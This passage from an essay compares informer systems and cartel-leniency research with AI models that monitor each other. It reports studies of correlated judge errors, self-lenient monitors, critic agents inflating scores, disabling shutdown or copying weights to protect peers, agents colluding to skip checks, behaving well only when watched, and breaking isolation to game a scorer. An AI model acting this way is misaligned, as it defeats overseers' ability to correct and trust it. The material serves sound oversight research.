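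In these games, the agent can't give less than the minimum and the principal sees exactly what the agent gave, whereas an employer who relies on informers can't set a minimum for insight or see how much a researcher held back. The closest real case is Landau. His minimum was the calculations the state assigned him, and he kept further ideas to himself. But he disliked the weapons programme for reasons of his own and might have held back just as much if nobody had been listening.

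### Paying people to inform on their partners

An authority can use surveillance to control people from above, but it can also try to turn people who share a secret against each other. Competition authorities do this with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Under a leniency rule, a firm that reports its own cartel escapes the fine.

*Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2003) argues that the rule could backfire by giving cartel members a way to punish a partner who breaks the agreement. Two firms that will meet only once might agree on a high price. Each can take all the customers by charging slightly less, and the cheated firm has no later chance to retaliate in the market. But it can report the cartel, and if leniency protects it, it loses nothing by reporting while its partner pays a fine. The threat of informing may then keep both firms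 to the agreement. However, the cheat can also report first, so theory alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore also studied the rule in a laboratory game that participants played only once.

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) point out that a single round probably makes leniency look better than it is, because someone who betrays a partner and never meets him again need not worry about losing that partner's cooperation. They had participants play repeatedly with the same opponents, which is much closer to the position of an informer in a laboratory or a camp.

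Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency and Reward*, compared several rules in a repeated game. Two participants acted as competing firms. Before setting prices, they could choose to form a cartel by discussing prices with each other. Depending on the rule, a participant who reported the cartel before an investigation began might escape the fine or earn a reward. An earlier version of the paper (2009) adds a rule that denied leniency to a cartel's ringleader. The results were as follows:

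| Rule | Cartels formed | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fines only | Fewer than with no law against cartels | Cartel prices rose |
| Fines with leniency | Fewer still | Surviving cartels became more stable |
| Leniency, but not for ringleaders | About as many as with ordinary leniency | Prices rose |
| Rewards for reporting | Participants reported cartels systematically | Prices fell to the competitive level |

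Cartel prices rose under fines because participants were willing to report a cartel, and pay the fine themselves, to punish a partner who had undercut them. The threat of being reported helped to keep the cartel together. Apesteguia and colleagues had feared this kind of strategic reporting. Excluding ringleaders from leniency may have raised prices for a similar reason, since a ringleader who gains nothing by reporting is a safer partner.

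Leniency without a reward removes the fine for a cartel member who reports, but it doesn't replace the profit the member gives up. Suppose a cartel is worth 100 to each member, and there is a one in ten chance that the authorities will discover it and fine each member 300. Staying silent is then worth 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 70 on average. A member who reports under leniency pays no fine but loses the 100, so silence is better unless the member expects another member to report first. A reward of more than 70 makes reporting worthwhile even without that expectation, unless another member offers something for silence.

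The 2009 version found differences between sessions in Stockholm and Rome, so results from one group of participants may not hold for another. In a cartel of two, anyone who reports is also confessing, so it is hard to profit from a false accusation. An informer in a laboratory, however, can accuse a colleague without admitting anything.

A reward could therefore do much more harm among researchers than among price-fixers. In the invented laboratory of 1,000 researchers, five of them disloyal, about one report in six was correct. If a reward led the informers to report all five disloyal researchers and 5% of the loyal ones, they would name about 50 innocent people, and only one report in eleven would be correct.

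### Comparing the studies with the archives

The statistics on trust and the secret police files support each other. Harrison argued from KGB records that fear of informers made people keep their opinions to themselves and avoid forming groups. Heavily watched East German counties had lower turnout and weaker political engagement, as one would expect if these habits outlasted the Stasi.

The cartel experiments also fit Heinzen's conclusion that investigators in the Gulag had to offer informers more than the officials who could reward their silence. Promising not to punish informers would not have been enough, just as some cartels survived when leniency was the only incentive to report. The Lithuanian handlers who paid their agents every month regardless of results got little in return, while participants in the experiment earned a reward only if they reported a cartel. But the experimenters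 could make sure that a reward went to someone who had reported a real cartel, while a KGB officer often had no way of knowing whether a report was true.

The evidence on effort is harder to reconcile. Scientists at Arzamas-16 and Los Alamos worked very hard, although the control experiments suggest that some people in heavily guarded laboratories would resentfully do the minimum. The scientists had strong motives that students in an experiment lack, such as patriotism or an interest in the physics. The surveillance also applied to nearly everyone, so a scientist had less cause to take it as a personal insult than an agent in the experiments whose principal had just chosen to control him. Both weapons projects also had priority for money and talent, which could have hidden a moderate loss of effort.

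The sources also differ on how much fear of arrest mattered. Landau seems to have feared arrest more than eavesdropping. In East Germany, however, Lichter and colleagues found that the effect of informers stayed the same when they accounted for political arrests. But by the 1980s the Stasi had quieter ways to punish people, such as blocking a promotion or a place at university, and these would not appear in the arrest figures. East Germans may have feared being reported as much as Landau did, even if the consequences were milder.

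The two versions of the Stasi study also differ on how willing the informers were. The 2016 version cites a 1967 survey in which 23% of informers said pressure had played a part in their recruitment. The 2019 version, relying on a different historian, says the Stasi very rarely compelled people. Harrison's Lithuanian cases suggest how both could be true, since a recruit with a compromising past could feel pressure without being threatened.

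## Experiments on AI models that judge or report on each other

A KGB handler often could not tell whether an informer had kept quiet about something or had never noticed it. Researchers can usually find this out with an AI model by showing it the same fault in a different setting. If the model recognises the fault there, its earlier failure to report it was not due to an inability to recognise it.

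### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without giving the judges the correct answers. The 39 had also taken the same 8,707 questions as a multiple-choice test, so the researchers knew how accurate each one was. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice test and the smaller Qwen 41%.

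This can happen without any favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge without an answer key relies on its own answer. If a weaker model makes a mistake that the judge would also make, the judge marks it as correct. The judge also underrates models better than itself, because it marks some of their right answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

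More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of judges to pick the better of two answers, then worked out how many independent judges each panel was worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an r of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an r of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4. They were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

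Suppose two monitors are each wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, the second would catch 92% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would catch only about 40%.

The errors of leading models from different companies were no less correlated, at 0.42 on average, than those of three Gemini models from Google, at 0.40. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better than either, at 93.3%. Weak judges are useful for catching mistakes that strong ones share, because they get different cases wrong, but they also make many mistakes of their own.

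Nobody told the judges in these studies to favour any model, and correlated errors are enough to explain the results. The judges were looking for wrong answers rather than misconduct, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller when a monitor has to spot sabotage.

### Leniency towards relatives and towards oneself

Judges share the mistakes of models from their own developer, but it is less clear whether they also favour those models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that they did, but the effect shrank by 61% after accounting for how predictable the wording of related models was to the judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards models from their own developers. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, found no material preference in Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick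 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Maverick gave generous scores to all models, which at first looked like a preference for its own family, and it ranked itself last of 25. The preference is probably small and comes largely from familiar wording.

Models seem to prefer model-written text in general. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. Over 21,828 choices, the models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general appeal would predict, which could be chance. The design would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more. But every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. These are old models, and preferring a product description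 is very different from excusing misconduct. Still, if monitors share a preference like this, replacing one with another would not remove it.

The bias is much stronger when a model reviews something it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested models from three families on code and on actions such as forwarding email. Each model rated the same action twice, once when it was presented for assessment in a new conversation and once when it appeared as the model's own previous step. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous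 step.

Models rated their own work too generously, and bad work benefited most. When a model rated code in a new conversation, working code had a 99% chance of scoring higher than broken code, but this fell to 89% when the model rated its code in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and it often disappeared when another model or a person had produced it. A developer who tests a monitor only on examples it did not produce will therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work.

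No one instructed the model to be lenient, and it was able to recognize the danger, since it did so in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues doubt that this leniency has the same cause as deliberate collusion, and compare it to the way people defend decisions they have already made. A developer can probably avoid much of it easily by having the monitor read the work in a new conversation.

### Protecting a colleague

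A model may also recognise a fault and deliberately leave it out of its report. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on LessWrong, describes an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which a "critic" agent assessed another agent's work. The researchers had designed the work to fail, and a low score would cause the other agent to be shut down. Some critics inflated the score. Others edited a settings file to disable the shutdown or, when asked to clear a server, copied the other agent's weights (the numbers that make up a model) to a safe place. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, said that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent.

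The critics also read a record of how well they had worked with the other agent. They protected good partners more than bad ones, but still protected the bad ones to some extent. The replication tested five of the original eight models and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but could not confirm its size. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

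The replication also tested whether models were loyal to other AI models in particular. It replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the agent. This suggests a general reluctance to harm a colleague, or perhaps a habit of playing a kind coworker in office stories. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly, treating the shutdown as unethical. A refusal can still hinder oversight, but at least the developer can see it.

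In 99% of the runs where the model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, according to another model that classified the transcripts. Correlated error therefore does not explain these results. The critic behaved more like an informer who leaves a friend out of a report than like a party to collusion, because the protected agent neither did nor promised anything. In the Qwen3.5 family of models, larger versions protected fellow agents less often, though the decline was uneven.

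Agents have also cooperated against a check outside a staged scenario. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work in isolation in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI turned a software repository into a shared message board. They then coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation which found that the agents were trying to make the test's scoring program pass tasks that nobody could solve. No person had directed them, so the cooperation was spontaneous, and it was far too elaborate for correlated error to explain. However, the agents under test conspired with each other against the scoring program, so this was not a case of a watcher conspiring with the agent it watches.

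The critics in Potter's experiment were assigned to assess a colleague, but an informer often has to decide whether to report something nobody has asked about. These experiments did not test whether a model that grades honestly when asked would also volunteer information.

### Approving work without checking it

Two agents can stop checking each other even when neither has anything to hide. In 2026, Shi and colleagues designed a game in which two agents each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The agents usually play ten rounds and remember the earlier ones. An agent may accept only after reading the other's complete work log. But the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so they can follow this rule only by rejecting the work.

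After each round, the agents learn whether the work was actually correct, and earn 10 points for each verdict that matched. In the version that Luo and colleagues studied, the work was correct about 87% of the time. The average reward for a verdict given without the log was therefore:

accept: 0.87 × 10 = 8.7 points

reject: 0.13 × 10 = 1.3 points

The scoring marks an agent that follows the rule as wrong in most rounds, and it rewards agents more for not checking when they are better at their tasks. The agents keep private notes, and by the fourth round one had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It then accepted, and the feedback marked this as correct. In 93.6% of Shi's runs, across ten models, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log.

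Shi and colleagues call this collusion. Nobody told the agents to break the rule, though the scoring rewarded them for doing so. Some pairs agreed on it in their messages, while in others one agent relaxed the rule privately and the other did the same. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports that a simple program could pick out most of these runs just from which words the agents used, because the agents openly discussed breaking the rule.

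To find out what would stop such pairs, Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, saved the histories of 45 pairs at the point where each agent had twice accepted work without the log. He then resumed each history many times, changing one thing each time. In one test, he let the agents exchange complete logs and planted faulty work for one of them to review. The reviewers accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The agents had stopped demanding evidence they could not get, rather than covering for each other, and they returned to checking as soon as they could. But neither agent had anything to gain from passing faulty work, so the test does not show what they would do if they benefited from hiding a fault.

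The habit was hard to break in other ways. The table shows how often both agents still accepted without the log:

| Change after the habit had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
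| Rewards stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had received no rewards never accepted without the log. The rewards started the habit, and the agents' memory kept it going. Deleting only part of the memory, such as the private notes or the old messages, usually did not end it.

When one agent was replaced after the rewards had stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted between 56% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. When the rewards continued, the newcomer often picked up the habit too. Among GPT-6-Luna agents, the habit returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs that paired an old agent with a new one, and in 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. With a newcomer from a different company, it returned in 69 of 90 runs. An authority that breaks up a pair but leaves the incentive in place may therefore only spread the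 problem.

This resembles the arrangement between Lithuanian handlers and the idle informers they kept paying. Correlated error played little part in it, because an agent that accepts without reading the log has not looked for faults.

A heavier penalty for approving bad work sounds like the obvious remedy. Luo and colleagues worked out how large it would have to be. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, with an extra penalty for accepting bad work. If the other agent is right a fraction *p* of the time, accepting without evidence still pays unless:

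extra penalty > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The extra penalty must be more than about 11 points when *p* is 0.87 and more than 36 when *p* is 0.95. It has to keep growing as agents improve.

Luo and colleagues trained a model on a different reward, which depended on the evidence rather than on whether a guess turned out to be right. An agent gained a point for a correct verdict after reading the full log, got nothing for rejecting without it, and lost a point for accepting without it. On task sequences the model had not seen in training, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, and they did their own tasks about as well as before. Trained agents kept to the rule even when paired with an untrained partner that broke it. Once the log arrived, they accepted as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. The method requires verifying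 that the evidence reached the agent, which was easy in this game but may not be in open-ended research.

Training can also create collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes agents fine-tuned on the replies of agents that had colluded when told to. In a pilot, the fine-tuned agents voted for the option the evidence did not support in 96% of cases, while the original model never did. No prompt mentioned collusion. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to collude, the result shows that a model can carry a collusive aim in its weights, but not that models develop one on their own.

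### Telling agents that someone is watching

The fourth row of the table comes closest to a direct test of whether surveillance changes behaviour. Agents that lost points without explanation mostly kept breaking the rule. A message naming the violation made GPT-6-Luna break it far less often, but the other two models still did so in more than 80% of rounds. These agents had been told that an auditor had caught them, which is a stronger warning than the possibility of an informer. A developer who had tested the warning only on GPT-6-Luna would have expected it to work well.

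Instructions may be even less effective than audits. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents tended to keep prices high without any explicit agreement, even when the prompt told them not to collude. Correlated behaviour could partly explain this, because agents that run on the same model may reason their way to the same high price. The researchers could also steer the agents towards collusion or competition without another model being able to tell the difference from their written reasoning. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might therefore miss collusion that raises prices for customers.

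Warning agents about monitoring can also teach them to behave well only when they think they are being watched. In one of Potter's scenarios, some critics graded accurately when they believed people were watching and protected the other agent when they believed nobody was. The prompt for the watched condition also included a threat of retraining or replacement, which may have influenced the critics more than being watched did.

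The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through successive stages of its training. The combined rate of misconduct hardly changed, from 16.3% after the first stage to 15.1% at the end. But copying the other agent's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only when watched rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. This is only one model, and a much weaker one than developers would use as a monitor. If the pattern holds for others, though, a developer who counted only the most blatant misconduct would overestimate how well training had worked.

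*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found that agents that colluded on instruction became harder to detect once they knew about the monitor. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that most models picked the most lenient monitor when they could choose their own.

### Why a team can miss what one agent would catch

A group of agents can fail to check each other even when none of them is lenient, dishonest or badly rewarded. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In one task, each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but an untreated patient with sepsis would die. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend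 no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and no one else would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money, and the researchers compared their decisions.

In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to trade off popularity against misinformation.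 The other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points on that task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they often did not see the harm. When they did see it, they were more likely to explain it away, ignore it or treat it as someone else's job.

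The researchers tried several changes to the team. For five arrangements, they estimated the gain over the ordinary team across all models. They then calculated how much of that gain disappears once one accounts for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
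|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was also responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file to fix a problem. The document, written by the project manager, seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program but no more likely to test the whole. Only the two together reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

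Correlated error can't explain the gap, because the single agent ran on the same model and caught what the team missed. Collusion can't explain it either. The agents shared a goal, and nobody had told or trained them to hide anything. They interpreted their jobs too narrowly, rather like the staff of a compartmentalized weapons laboratory.

The explanation is less certain outside the sepsis task. Teams building the recommender also tested less and passed problems on, but this accounted for the gap consistently only with Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, and appointing an independent ethics lead more than closed this gap. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to begin with. All the models came from Anthropic, and a Claude model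 classified the agents' behaviour and scored the proposals, so its blind spots may have affected the results.

The remedies that failed were those most like mutual surveillance. In the sepsis task, the researchers had coders review each other's work, gave each coder a separate reviewer, and told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. They also told all the coders that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem, whoever had caused it. None of these changes reliably closed the gap.

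## Whether the human record applies to AI monitors

Heinzen argued that corrupt Gulag officials could offer informers more to stay silent than investigators could offer them to talk. Economists have a general theory of such bargains. It applies when a watcher, human or not, responds to incentives, the party being watched has something to offer, and the authority cannot see the deal.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an early version of an influential 1986 article, describes a workshop with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only how many parts arrive, so the supervisor checks a sample and reports how many were faulty. If the owner can see every payment among the three, honest reports are easy to get. The owner docks the worker's pay for faulty parts but pays the supervisor the same wage whatever the report, so the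 supervisor has no reason to lie.

Secret payments ruin this arrangement. A bad report costs the worker money, so the worker and the supervisor both gain if they hide the faults and split the money the worker would have lost. In this extreme example, the supervisor's reports become worthless, and the owner is better off not hiring a supervisor. The owner does better if a later result, such as customer complaints, gives a clue to the true quality, because the owner can then tie the supervisor's pay to that result.

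Colluding parties usually exchange favours rather than money, because a cash payment would be too easy to prove. Tirole mentions foremen who cover for their workers and get a quieter workshop in return, and defence contractors who give jobs to the officials they dealt with. A contractor can always claim to have hired the official for his talent. No court will enforce such a deal, but the two sides can enforce it themselves if they expect to go on working together.

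### The price of silence

A simplified version of the theory shows when a violator can buy a watcher. Suppose that the violator would lose L if the watcher reported. The watcher earns a reward r for reporting. Concealment carries a penalty P, which the watcher suffers with probability p. Secret deals are awkward to arrange, so only a share k of what the violator gives up reaches the watcher. The violator will give up at most L, and therefore cannot buy silence if:

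r + pP > kL

Suppose L = 100, k = 0.5, r = 10 and pP = 20. A watcher that stays silent gives up the reward of 10 and faces an expected penalty of 20, so it will want at least 30. The violator must give up 60 for the watcher to receive 30. Since 60 is well below 100, the violator will make the deal. To prevent this, the authority could raise the reward above 30, or make secret deals so wasteful that k falls below 0.3.

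Both are harder than they look. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, point out that rewards large enough to stop bribery also tempt supervisors to extort money from innocent people. They conclude that an employer may do best to allow some bribery but should never tolerate extortion. As for k, *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) argues that the cost of making a secret deal depends on the stakes and the parties' attitudes to risk. In the camps, k may even have been above 1, since an official gave up almost nothing by assigning a prisoner an easier job, and the job could save the prisoner's life.

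Harsher punishment for the violator can backfire too. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows that it raises the bribe the violator is willing to offer. It may still deter people from breaking the rules, but it makes watchers more expensive to keep honest when someone does break them.

A violator can also bribe a watcher not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, find that an employer can ignore this danger if looking is cheap and likely to find something.

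### Two watchers who can betray each other

If there is a second watcher on the same terms, the violator loses 100 when either one reports, so the violator has to buy the silence of both. That costs 120, which is more than their silence is worth. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) reaches a similar conclusion for government, that splitting oversight among several self-interested regulators can leave each with less power to abuse and make collusion easier to prevent.

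The authority can go further and set the watchers against each other. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), an employer sends two corruptible supervisors to inspect the same worker. If their reports differ, the employer rewards the one who told the truth and punishes the other. Suppose that the worker can offer each supervisor at most 50, and that the reward and the penalty are both 60. One supervisor's payoffs are then as follows:

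| | The other supervisor reports | The other supervisor conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Report** | 0 | 60 |
| **Conceal** | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Each supervisor is better off reporting, whatever the other does, so both report and the employer gets the truth without paying a reward. The scheme works only if the supervisors cannot communicate and do not expect to play the same game again.

It also requires two supervisors every time, which may be too expensive. The employer could save money by sending the second one only occasionally and threatening a much larger penalty, but this can fail however large the penalty is. If the worker has bribed both supervisors, neither exposes the other and nobody pays the penalty. This can happen whether the employer always tells the supervisors who came first or never does.

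Kofman and Lawarrée propose that the employer sometimes tell the second supervisor that he is second, and keep the worker guessing. The employer sends a second supervisor only after the first has reported nothing wrong, so one who finds misconduct and knows he is second also knows that his colleague took a bribe. Because he is certain to collect the reward for reporting, he will demand more to stay silent than the worker can afford. For example, if the worker stands to lose 100, and the employer sends a second supervisor half the time and tells half of those their position, the published formulas require a reward above 80 and a combined reward and penalty above 300.

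A random second check like this would have taken up a good deal of a KGB officer's month. With AI monitors it takes fairly little effort, since the developer only has to run another model.

### Watchers who fail together

The arithmetic changes if the watchers are alike. Suppose that each fails to report a violation with probability q, and that the correlation between their failures is c. The chance that both fail is:

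q² + c × q × (1 − q)

With q = 0.2, the results are:

| How alike the watchers are | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Independent (c = 0) | 4% |
| Partly alike (c = 0.5) | 12% |
| Identical (c = 1) | 20% |

Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between models' errors in judging answers. It was 0.56 among three leading models and 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. If their errors in detecting misconduct were equally correlated, two leading models would both miss it about 13% of the time, and a leading model and a small one would both miss it about 5% of the time.

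When AI monitors are alike, it can also be easier to keep them from reporting a violation. A violator who relies on favours has to do one for each watcher, but a misleading argument that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade another, and repeating it takes no extra effort.

A violator does not have to pay watchers who share its aims. A watcher who would lose S if the violation were exposed will report it only when the authority makes r + pP greater than kL + S. In the example, a watcher whose S is more than 30 will keep quiet without payment, so even a hundred such watchers would add nothing to what the violator pays. Potter's critics are close to this case, because they protected other agents that had offered them nothing.

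### Borrowing the rules against cartels

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between AI monitors and the informers of a secret police. The nearest human analogy is in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning of human extinction from AI. It likens people who rely on AIs to oversee each other to children trying to get a city of sociopaths to make them rulers forever. In the analogy, even sociopaths who don't like each other have every reason to look for a deal among themselves as the moment of handing over power approaches.

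This is a fair warning about watchers who all stand to lose from doing their job, but it assumes that AI monitors will have aims that conflict with the job, which is the point most in doubt. Secret police forces usually had both willing and unwilling people to draw on. Some of the Lithuanian engineers informed willingly, for instance, and the KGB could use them to check others.

Idowu and colleagues make a more detailed comparison in their January 2026 paper, but with cartels and corrupt officials instead of informers. They sort the human remedies into five groups and look for a counterpart to each among AI agents:

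| Remedy used on people | Counterpart for AI agents | A difficulty they raise |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, bans and prison | Lower rewards, fewer tools, or exclusion | An excluded agent can come back as a slightly altered copy |
| Leniency and rewards for whistleblowers | Immunity for the first agent to report, or agents whose job is to report | False reports, and agents that take turns to collude and confess |
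| Monitoring and audits | Logs of messages, actions and memory, with random inspections | Similar agents may behave alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Less communication, changing partners and a wider mix of models | The same limits hinder useful cooperation |
| Governance | Separate overseers, rotation and a human power to shut agents down | Far more interactions than people can review |

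The closest thing to an informer on this list is a peer agent that does ordinary work and earns a bounty whenever an overseer verifies a violation it reported. Idowu and colleagues think such an agent doesn't have to be right every time, because even uncertain reports raise the risk of detection and may deter other agents. But they worry that reporting could distract the agent from its main work, and that colluding agents could learn to punish those that report.

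Some of the remedies have support from simulations or theory. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing agents learned to keep prices high, then largely stopped once the penalty for above-average prices was big enough. They also describe Banerjee's proposal to protect an agent that breaks a cartel by cutting its price. If the others retaliate with cuts of their own, the operator makes up the agent's lost revenue. In theory, this guarantee is enough to start a race to cut prices, and the operator never has to pay. Gulag investigators could offer informers nothing as reliable. Both results concern simple markets where the operator can see every price, and Idowu and colleagues did not test the full set of remedies themselves.

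They acknowledge two larger doubts. The first is that it is hard to trace a collusive result to a particular part of a model or its training, whereas investigators of a human cartel can trace a decision to the person who made it. It is also unclear whether to blame the company that built the underlying model, the one that adapted it or the one that set the agents to work together. The second doubt is that a model that drifted into collusion during training may have no internal notion that it is colluding, and so would have nothing to confess in exchange for leniency. A human informer who shielded a friend, by contrast, knew what he was leaving out of his reports.

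The other doubt is whether an investigator can tell coordination from correlation. Recognising collusion requires knowing how honest agents would have behaved, and for new uses of AI there may be no baseline to compare against. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode with the agents' communication disturbed or partly removed. If the suspicious pattern disappears, the agents were probably coordinating through that channel. If it persists, they may behave alike without coordinating, or they may be two copies of the same model colluding tacitly. The investigator then needs a further test, such as checking whether one of them reports the same fault when it has no reason to hide it.

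The remedies can also interfere with each other. Stopping agents from talking may prevent a conspiracy but also keep an agent from reporting one. Idowu and colleagues treat the five groups mostly separately and leave these interactions to later research.

### Fear and reward

Informers obeyed partly because a handler could ruin their lives or improve them. A model has no family or freedom to lose, and a threat in its instructions may never be carried out. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that pricing agents generally colluded only marginally less when researchers told them that someone would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts or both. An agent whose prompt hinted at collusion colluded considerably more when told that its thoughts would be monitored, although its written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before.

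Fear of arrest had a much clearer effect on Landau than penalties had on the models in Cahyono's experiment, where even a penalty that came with an explanation worked well on only one of the three. Nobody should expect the deterrent effect of a secret police to carry over to models in general.

The record on rewards is a better guide if it is applied to training. The agents in Shi's game learned from rewards to break a rule, and training on a different reward largely undid the damage. A developer can build the formula's r and P into the scores used to train the model, without having to frighten it or offer it the cash or early release that human informers receive.

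The handler's difficulty in knowing what to reward does carry over to AI monitors. If a developer scores a monitor by how many violations it reports, training will favour false alarms, much as a bounty can encourage false accusations. Scoring it by correct reports avoids this only where the developer can check them. Training also shapes a model's behaviour in situations like those it has already encountered, which may not include the one where a failure to report would matter most.

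### Private communication

No police force could hear everything researchers said to each other, but an AI developer can log every message that passes through its own systems and can often stop two monitors from exchanging any. Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme depends on this kind of separation, so it looks easier to run with models than with people.

Agents have nevertheless found ways to communicate that nobody gave them. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a public website during a task that only allowed them to read the internet. They used the site mainly to help each other succeed at the task. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that current AIs can already send each other secret messages. Idowu and colleagues note that agents might also coordinate without words, through the timing or order of their actions. A developer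 with a complete log may therefore still fail to notice that the agents are communicating.

A private conversation doesn't prove wrongdoing, either. The tests in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* include groups that only look collusive, such as agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents whose costs give them an open reason to make the same choice. A detector that flags these groups relies on appearances, as investigators at the Manhattan Project often did.

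On balance, the human record applies poorly to monitors that the developer has actually isolated, because informers lived with their targets. It applies better to agents that share files, tools or internet access.

### Copies of the same model

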